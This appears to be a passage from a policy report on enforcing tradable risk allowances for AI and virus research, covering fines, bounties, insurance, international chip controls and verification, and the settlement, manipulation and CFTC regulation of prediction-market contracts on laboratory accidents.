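| 100% | 90% | 90% | $333 million |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | $6 billion |

In the last row, the fine is $600 million per missing allowance, 20 times the market price. The law should set the fine as a multiple of the price, because a fixed sum would make cheating attractive whenever allowances are expensive. Inspections also have to be unpredictable. A laboratory that knows it won't be inspected this year faces no penalty, even if the average chance of an inspection is high.

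Frequent small checks can catch evasion as well as a rare large one. Dean and Larsen would have each report describe perhaps 30 projects that the company has not counted as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing power. If 2 percent of the computing power used by such projects really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one mislabeled project appears among the 30 would be 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or 45 percent. If readers recognized only one in five mislabeled projects from the description, the chance of detection would fall to 11 percent per report but still reach 96 percent over a year of 26 reports. The yearly figure assumes that each report gives readers an independent chance of detection, but a disguise that fooled them once might keep fooling them.

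### Fines that a company cannot pay

The gain from cheating may be much larger than the price of the allowances. A company that thought a secret training run would win the race to build advanced AI might value it at $20 billion. A judgment-proof company would not fear a fine beyond its means, so the largest useful fine takes everything it owns, including what it gained by cheating. If W is what the company was worth before and G is the gain, cheating does not pay only if:

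chance of detection > G / (W + G)

| Company's worth before cheating | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $20 billion | 4.8% |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | 29% |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | 95% |

Raising the nominal fine would not change any of these figures. For the startup in the last row, the enforcer needs near-certain detection or a different kind of penalty, such as prison for the executives or loss of access to chips. It could also require a deposit before the project starts, or insurance that pays the fine.

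A fine for breaking the rules has a major advantage over liability for damage, because the company owes it as soon as someone proves the breach, whether or not harm has followed. A court can therefore fine a company for taking an unlawful risk of extinction, instead of waiting for damage that no court would survive to punish.

### Bounties backed by insurance

Extinction Bounties, an online proposal to let private parties find dangerous research, combines fines with insurance and rewards. The law would set a very large fine for each forbidden activity, such as training a more powerful AI model. Anyone who might owe the fine would carry insurance to pay it, either because the law required insurance or because nobody would do business with them without it. Anyone in the world could earn a bounty, paid out of the fine, by supplying evidence that led to a conviction.

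The project credits Hanson, who proposed this system for nearly all crime in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a January 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson did not claim to have invented its parts. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces one of them to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who suggested in 1974 that law enforcers keep the fines they collect. An officer who can keep a $1,000 fine has no reason to take a $500 bribe. Other writers imagined insurers that would compensate crime victims and then hunt down the criminals, while Hanson wanted potential offenders to hold the insurance.

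Bounties could greatly increase the chance of detection, since a laboratory's own staff know more than any inspector. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, compared with 18 percent if only 20 people know. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* similarly argues that a frontier AI project needs so much equipment and so many specialists that it is hard to conceal. Bounties would be much less likely to expose one person working alone with a few chips.

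The insurance makes the fine collectible, but it also creates moral hazard, so the scheme depends on insurers watching their clients. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* imagines a chemist whose insurer wants a quarter of her salary because it has seen evidence that her new employer is careless. Insurers could offer lower premiums to clients who share their logs, and those who refused would look riskier. *The Forward* also cites a real example from aviation, where insurers refuse to cover airlines that neglect maintenance and training. Unlike a crash, though, a secret training run may go unnoticed by both the insurer and the regulator.

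In Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson would set the fine for an offense by dividing the harm by the chance of catching it, then adding the cost of enforcement. Suppose a company runs an unauthorized project with a 200-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so with a 25 percent chance of detection the fine would be $8 billion plus enforcement costs. If the regulator instead counted the lives of everyone on Earth at $10 million each, the fine would be $64 trillion, about 58 times the capital of all American property and casualty insurers.

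An allowance market does not need fines on that scale. The cap already sets the permitted amount of risk, so the fine only has to make cheating unprofitable. If laboratory A hides 10 units to save $300 million, with the same 25 percent chance of detection, a fine of just over $1.2 billion is enough. Insurers could plausibly cover a fine of that size.

### False accusations and hush money

Large rewards encourage weak cases as well as strong ones. If the bounty is $100 million and a lawsuit costs $1 million, suing is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning exceeds 1 percent. Hanson would make bounty hunters responsible for the harm they cause. If an accuser had to pay the laboratory $20 million after losing, suing would be worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeded 17.5 percent. That rule might deter an honest engineer who could not afford to lose, unless an investor or insurer backed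 her. Hanson also suggests that courts could drop juries and accept weaker proof once bounty hunters replaced the police, but those changes would make false convictions more likely.

Blackmail is a more serious problem because a guilty laboratory and the bounty hunter who catches it can both gain from keeping quiet. Suppose the fine is $1.2 billion and the bounty is $300 million. Both would be better off if the laboratory paid the hunter $700 million to stay silent. Overcoming Bias' *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* recommends keeping the bounty close to the fine, which leaves less room for such deals. With a bounty of $1.1 billion, the laboratory could save at most $100 million by buying silence. But the bounty must not exceed the fine, or people could profit by breaking the rule and having a friend report them.

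Competition among hunters would also help, since a laboratory that pays one off may soon be approached by another. But hunters have sometimes taken money to lose a case on purpose, in places where a failed trial prevents anyone from bringing the same charge again. Hanson replies that police have done all these things too, and are better at protecting one another.

The fictional story in *The Forward* accidentally illustrates the danger. An insurer obtains proof that the chemist's employer is cutting corners, but keeps it in a vault and never tells the public. After the company fails, the insurer is rumored to have secretly sold the evidence to the company's founder for much more than it paid. *The Forward* presents this insurer as a sensible judge of risk, but a regulator would want the evidence used in court.

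Extinction Bounties predicts that employees who cannot trust one another will find it hard to hide wrongdoing, but they might stop recording near misses or discussing worrying test results. An assessor would then have less evidence about lawful projects. Bounty hunters could also cause harm by gathering evidence. For example, a hunter might steal the instructions for making a dangerous virus to prove that a laboratory made it. Hanson leaves privacy and the ownership of evidence for later. A regulator could still pay hunters the bounty but require them to report suspicions to a certified inspector, who would collect the evidence.

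Courts remain essential, and the definition of the offense matters especially. Extinction Bounties would leave it "a little fuzzy", with current AI models acceptable and more powerful ones probably not. An insurer can hardly price the risk of breaking such a rule, and the outcome of a case would depend on the judge. Allowances provide a clearer test, since a court only has to decide whether a laboratory held enough of them and told its assessor the truth. One of Hanson's readers worried that judges have often excused people they sympathized with, and that adding a profit motive to an unjust system would multiply the injustice.

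### Research that moves abroad

A country can enforce its cap perfectly and still achieve little if the research moves elsewhere. In the example of the three laboratories, the cap removes 45 units of risk. Suppose 20 of those units come from projects that move abroad, where weaker safeguards double their risk. Those projects then create 40 units of risk, so total risk worldwide falls by only 5 units.

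AI companies might not even have to move their staff, because they can rent computing power in another country. The government could respond by requiring allowances from any company with its headquarters or staff in the home country, wherever the chips are. It would then need records from foreign data centers.

Leakage also occurs when foreign rivals catch up. AI may differ from carbon here, because a slowdown in one country can slow the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. On these estimates, a strict American cap could run for about a year before laboratories outside the scheme began to take the lead.

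Countries with similar caps could recognize one another's audits, so that a company operating in several of them would need only one audit. But a company would prefer to be audited in the country with the most lenient auditors, just as it would prefer the insurer with the lowest estimate of its risk. If the countries also let laboratories trade across borders, allowances would flow to laboratories whose risk was understated, as they did to laboratory A. Countries should therefore agree on how to measure risk before they link their markets, and keep the right to repeat a sample of one another's audits.

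### Conditions on the supply of chips

Access to chips could give other countries a reason to join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The proposal is based on the treaty system for nuclear materials, but the chip supply is more concentrated. Each kind of equipment subject to nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

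The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar check at the point of use. A developer would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before supplying the computing power. A developer might split its run into smaller jobs to avoid the rule, but Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this.

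Such conditions only work on countries that cannot make or smuggle in enough chips. They also do not restrict virus research, which does not need AI chips, so countries would have to rely on inspections and informants to police it.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia plans to check the location of chips at specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The checks would locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. They would not show what the chip is computing.

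### What rival countries can verify

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that an agreement may be politically possible only if each country can tell whether the others are complying. A domestic auditor can work in a company's offices and rely on the police if someone lies to her, but a foreign auditor may face a government that helps the company cheat.

The UN board wrote in June 2025 that outsiders could verify several things now or soon, including how much computing power a developer uses, roughly where that computing power is located, and how much of it goes to training. They could not reliably verify how an AI model works inside. Between rivals, even the simpler checks require tamper-resistant hardware that both sides have examined for hidden flaws. The board found that experts disagreed on whether checks built into chips could work between states. The most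 optimistic expected them to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought them impossible.

Researchers are working on ways to show what a developer did without giving the inspector full access to the model. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods such as cryptographic proofs and repeating part of a computation. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and checking with inspectors and satellites that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centers run again for permitted work.

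An international allowance market would need those better tools, because its purpose is to let some risky research continue. A satellite may show that a data center is off, but not whether a running one has used 100 allowances or 200. Until the tools exist, countries that distrust each other could agree to a shutdown more easily than to a trading scheme.

### Where a state is still necessary

Private parties could do much of the enforcement within a country, but each of their tasks depends on something only a government can supply.

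| Task | Who could do it | What the government must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Record computing power | Laboratories and cloud providers | Require the records and punish false ones |
| Audit the records | Independent firms | Certify the firms and protect them from the companies they audit |
| Find hidden projects | Employees and bounty hunters | Set the bounty and judge the evidence |
| Guarantee that fines are paid | Insurers | Make the insurance compulsory |

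Hanson, who would privatize more of the law than almost anyone, accepts most of this division. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?*, the state still defines crimes, decides whether each accusation is true, and sets the fines and bounties. He would punish every offense with an ordinary fine except failing to hold insurance, since an uninsured person may be unable to pay.

Private groups have sometimes paid for law enforcement. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* shows how associations overcame the temptation to let others pay by combining the deterrence of crime with mutual insurance for their members. AI companies could likewise sign a contract that set a cap, put down deposits, and forfeit them for cheating. This might work well among the companies that signed, but it would not bind a laboratory that refused because it thought the danger exaggerated. That laboratory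 would also be the most likely to run the experiment the others had declined. Someone has to be able to impose the cap on it and collect the penalty without its consent. No authority can do this between countries, and the nearest substitute is the power of a few chip-making countries to refuse to sell chips.

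## Settling contracts, preventing manipulation and obtaining legal permission

When risk estimates come from a betting market, someone has to decide which bets have won. This is simple for a contract on an election, but much harder for one on a laboratory accident, which happens out of public view and which the laboratory would prefer to keep secret.

### Wording a contract on an accident

In the earlier flu example, the event that traders could judge best was the first one, a worker's exposure to the virus. Suppose an exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if there is an exposure at laboratory A in 2027. Traders will ask whether a torn glove counts, and what happens if the laboratory discovers in 2028 that a filter failed the previous December. A workable contract has to answer such questions in advance:

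- The event is that the virus reaches a worker's airways, eyes, mouth or broken skin.
- It must happen in 2027 but may come to light later.
- A named inspector decides, using the laboratory's incident log, its filter records and blood tests of the staff.
- Theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts do not count.
- The inspector rules by March 31, 2028. If she has found no exposure by then, the contract pays nothing.

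Leaving out deliberate acts is partly a legal precaution. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American prediction markets, can block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war or unlawful activity. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal from June, explains that neutral wording does not exempt a contract. A contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination, because killing him is one way to remove him. It would be acceptable if it paid out only for causes such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

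The exclusion also prevents a saboteur from collecting if the inspector recognizes the sabotage. But the inspector must now decide why the exposure happened as well as whether it did, and the price no longer includes the risk of theft or misuse.

### How long proof of causation can take

An inspector could usually confirm an exposure within weeks. Tracing a pandemic to one laboratory might take years or prove impossible, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. AI's role in causing harm may be unclear even when everyone knows who was responsible. Abaluck's sample forecast counts a million deaths only if access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause, so a judge would have to decide whether the attackers could have succeeded without it.

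As with other long-running contracts, delay would distort the price unless the exchange paid interest on the stakes. The exchange could also settle sooner by basing payouts on a panel's estimate. If the panel concludes after two years that there is a 60 percent chance the outbreak began in laboratory A, the exchange could pay 60 cents for each "yes" share and 40 cents for each "no" share. However, traders would then be betting on the panel's opinion.

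### An inspector, a court or a vote

| Who rules | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named inspector | Quick, and can enter the laboratory | One person to bribe or threaten |
| A court | Can compel witnesses and hear appeals | May take years |
| A vote of token holders | Needs no central authority | Voters may have money on the outcome and cannot inspect anything |

The exchange Polymarket uses the third method for disputed contracts on its blockchain market. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome, and those who own more tokens get more votes. In June 2026, a $345 million contract on peace with Iran came into dispute after the parties reached an interim agreement. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the contract required "permanent" peace. Although news of the agreement was public, traders disagreed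 about whether it met that requirement.

A vote by token holders to settle a contract is safe only if buying a majority costs more than the buyer could win by changing the result. Suppose honest voters hold $10 million of tokens. A trader who buys $11 million of tokens can outvote them, and if she stands to win $50 million when the wrong answer prevails, she gains $39 million even if the scandal makes her tokens worthless. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

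An inspector is the best choice to settle a contract on a laboratory accident, because token holders cannot find out what happened inside the building. The exchange could hold the money for a month after her ruling so that anyone with evidence of bribery could go to court.

### Four reasons to move a price

Far more money is at stake in the allowance market than in the prediction market, which makes manipulation tempting. Suppose a sponsor runs the exposure contract with the automated market maker described earlier, with b set at $1 million. The assessor counts 50 allowances for each percentage point in the price, and allowances cost $1 million each.

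| Trader | What the trader does | Average result of the bet | Effect outside the prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Pushes the price from a correct 4% down to 2% | Loses $7,900 | Saves $100 million on allowances |
| An opponent | Pushes the price from a correct 2% up to 4% | Loses $6,300 | Adds $100 million to the laboratory's bill |
| An insider | Learns that the chance has risen from 2% to 4% and moves the price there | Gains $7,900 | The bill becomes more accurate |
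| A saboteur | Pushes the price from 2% to 50%, then causes an exposure | Gains $3.2 million | A worker may fall ill |

The laboratory even makes a profit of $20,600 if no exposure happens. It loses $693,000 if one does.

A manipulator's losses reward the traders who correct the price. This is the usual defense of prediction markets, but here the losses are too small to deter the laboratory. If other traders corrected the price every day for six months and the laboratory pushed it down again each time, the laboratory would lose about $1.4 million on average and still save $100 million. For a single push to cost as much as it saved, b would have to be $12.6 billion, and the sponsor could lose $41 billion.

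The regulator therefore has to rely on rules. It could forbid laboratories to trade in contracts on their own projects, directly or through anyone else, and identify every trader to enforce the ban. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that American exchanges must collect information on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, which will give them much of the necessary data. It would also help if an assessor treated the price as one piece of evidence, so that no trade automatically changed anyone's bill. The CFTC worries about similar manipulation of contracts on terrorism, where people planning an attack could buy "no" shares to make the target look safe.

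An opponent might be a rival company or an activist who wants the research stopped. If the contract refunds all bets when a project is cancelled, an opponent who gets it cancelled by bidding up the estimated risk loses no money. One safeguard comes from *Grass Root Bureaucrats* (Marx, 2010), which proposes markets in the survival of endangered species. It would require traders to publish all the information behind their bets and would bar the wildlife agency's staff from trading. An assessor could then ignore a price rise that nobody had explained.

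### Insiders and saboteurs

Insider trading makes the price more accurate, and Hanson would allow it for that reason. The engineer in the earlier example, who noticed a failed air filter, has just the kind of knowledge that would improve the price. However, she earns the most if she buys her shares before telling anyone about the filter, which gives her a financial incentive to delay the repair.

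In the United States, a CFTC rule forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. In April 2026 the agency charged a US service member with using secrets about a military operation to bet on contracts related to Maduro. The platform was not registered with the CFTC, so the case is little evidence of how well registered exchanges detect such trades, but it shows that a few people with secret information will use it if they can.

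The CFTC looks less favorably on certain contracts when the only people with any insight are forbidden to trade, because the price then contains little information. This is often the case with research risk, where only people barred from trading know the results of a secret safety test. A law could release laboratory staff from confidentiality on safety matters, but paying them directly for reports to the inspector seems simpler and does not reward delay.

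Sabotage is the least likely of the four abuses but the worst. A worker who bought shares until the price reached 50 percent would risk $673,000 and could win $3.2 million by puncturing her own glove. The exchange could limit each trader to 10,000 shares, which would reduce her winnings to less than $10,000. The limit would also reduce an insider's expected reward for honest information from $7,900 to about $200.

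Sports betting offers some experience with bettors who can influence the outcome. The CFTC cites an American basketball referee who pleaded guilty after using inside information in a betting scheme. In its June proposal, the CFTC expected to reject contracts on a particular athlete's injury because they could encourage someone to hurt the athlete, they would make private medical information valuable, and a doctor's diagnosis is not objective enough to settle a bet. All three reasons apply to a contract on a laboratory worker's infection.

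The CFTC was much more comfortable with contracts on final scores and season totals, because no single player can easily determine them and attempts to manipulate them leave visible patterns. The equivalent for research would be a contract on the number of exposures at all licensed laboratories in a year. That contract would be hard to manipulate, but it would not show which laboratory needed more allowances. An assessor could still use it to check whether her estimates for individual laboratories added up to a believable total.

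### When honesty costs $100 million

Charging for risk gives laboratories a reason to hide accidents, with or without a prediction market. Suppose reporting one exposure would lead the assessor to raise her estimate for that step from 2 to 4 percent, which would cost the laboratory $100 million. If an inspector has a 25 percent chance of discovering a concealed exposure, the fine must exceed $400 million to deter concealment.

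A prediction market can also give employees a personal motive to hide or cause accidents. Those who hold "no" shares lose money when a colleague reports an exposure, and those who hold "yes" shares gain from accidents. Barring employees from holding either would be safest. The regulator could instead pay a modest reward for each report, enough to compensate for an hour of paperwork but too little to tempt anyone to get infected deliberately.

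The inspector should also collect evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty, such as blood samples from randomly chosen workers. If a contract pays only when the laboratory reports an exposure, the laboratory decides the outcome. Traders would then estimate the laboratory's honesty as well as its safety, and the most secretive laboratory would get the lowest price.

### What a public price gives away

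Publishing a price for the risk of theft at each laboratory would help thieves choose a target. In the earlier calculation, theft accounted for 20 of the flu project's 120 allowances. If a second laboratory needed 400 allowances for theft, anyone who wanted the virus would know to try there first. Keeping the prediction market secret would not be enough, because the number of allowances a laboratory hands in reveals its assessed risk. The regulator would also have to keep the breakdown of allowances by risk confidential, and for some projects the total.

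For AI, the danger is a sudden price change. Suppose a contract pays out if testers find that a new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and its price jumps from 5 to 90 cents overnight. Everyone learns that the model probably can, including people who want to use it that way. Rivals may also learn that the developer has made a breakthrough. Keeping the price secret until the developer had fixed the problem would reduce the harm, but outside traders could no longer respond to one another's information.

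Marx's rule that traders publish their evidence works well for salamander counts but badly for viruses, where the evidence could be dangerous to publish. Traders in contracts on a dangerous technology could instead give their evidence to the assessor in confidence. The CFTC similarly wants people with information about specific crimes to go to the authorities, because revealing it through a public market could hamper an investigation. It also fears that contracts on intelligence activities would give foreign spies another reason to approach people with security clearances. A closed market among a few dozen vetted specialists would leak less, but it would lose a market's main advantage over an expert panel, which is that anyone with useful information can take part.

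### From the Policy Analysis Market to the rule of December 2026

The US Department of Defense tried to set up a public market of this kind in 2003. Its Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design, would have let people bet on political and military events in the Middle East. News reports presented it as a futures market in terrorist attacks, and Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as betting on terrorism. Marx recounts that the department shut the project down because of the public reaction. The New York Times reported the plan on its front page on July 29 and its cancellation the next day, so the market's ability to forecast was never tested.

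Seven years later, Congress passed the law that now governs such contracts. It lets the CFTC prohibit a contract involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a new rule for making these decisions. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that there is no automatic ban, but the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts on terrorism, assassination or war.

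An exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law. A review then runs as follows:

1. The CFTC has to start the review within 10 days of the listing and explain its concerns in writing by day 15.
2. The exchange can propose changes or safeguards by day 30.
3. The agency's staff can make a recommendation by day 60, and the exchange can reply by day 70.
4. The commissioners can issue an order by day 90. If they don't, the contract may stay on the market.

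The review covers contracts whose payout depends on one of the listed activities. Accidents are not on the list. Applying the June proposal's reasoning to research risk gives roughly the following results.

| Contract pays if | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Terrorists abroad release a virus from a laboratory | Almost certain rejection |
| A virus from a foreign laboratory causes an outbreak, for any reason | Subject to review, because the reason could be terrorism |
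| A laboratory accident causes an outbreak, with deliberate acts excluded | Probably outside the review |
| Licensed laboratories report more than 50 exposures in a year | Probably outside the review, and the hardest for one person to manipulate |

Contracts outside the review must still meet the ordinary listing requirements, including that nobody can readily manipulate them. That could be a serious obstacle for a contract whose outcome one worker can decide with a pin. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the final rule keeps the distinction between broad results and individual acts, at least for sport. The CFTC could also add disasters to the list if it decided they were similar enough to the activities already on it.

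It is still unclear how far the states can interfere. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes lawsuits between exchanges and state gambling authorities over whether event contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative under federal control. The CFTC says the states have no authority over these contracts, and Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the agency has proposed putting this view into its regulations. An exchange that opened a research-risk market now might be sued by a state even if it had federal approval.

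Britain regulates such contracts mainly as gambling. Its Gambling Act 2005 covers bets on the likelihood of almost anything and requires a company that runs a betting exchange to have a license from the Gambling Commission. Interfering with an event to win a bet is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The British approach therefore concentrates on who runs the exchange and whether anyone cheats, while the American rule also covers whether the subject is suitable for a market.

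### Agreements between AI companies

AI companies that set up their own cap by contract might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Arguing that the agreement serves a good purpose is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

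The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Sharing safety test results doesn't restrict anyone's output, but agreeing that each company will use no more than 15 percent of its computing power for capabilities research restricts competition directly, and a customer or smaller rival could sue. Trading allowances under such an agreement would increase the risk, since the companies would be dividing up a limited total and discussing its price.

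In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that AI companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a special antitrust waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. But his argument covers collective safety work, and a joint limit on development would be harder to defend under antitrust law. A cap imposed by law would be much safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. They would still have to buy and sell allowances through an auction or exchange and avoid agreeing on bids.

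### Who could issue allowances today

No American agency has clear authority to issue allowances for AI risk. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and his administration has since developed what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Companies would struggle to trade rights under the framework without knowing its terms.

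The White House and several leading AI companies have released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as voluntary and a path toward self-regulation. It may lead to better audits, but a voluntary document gives no agency the power to issue allowances.

Creating that power would almost certainly take an act of Congress. The American sulfur dioxide market, for example, began with a law Congress passed in 1990. A licensing system could become a cap if Congress limited the number of licenses and let companies trade them.

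The CFTC could not create the allowances, but it would probably oversee futures contracts on them. The law it enforces defines a commodity as almost any good, service, right or interest, except onions and box-office receipts.
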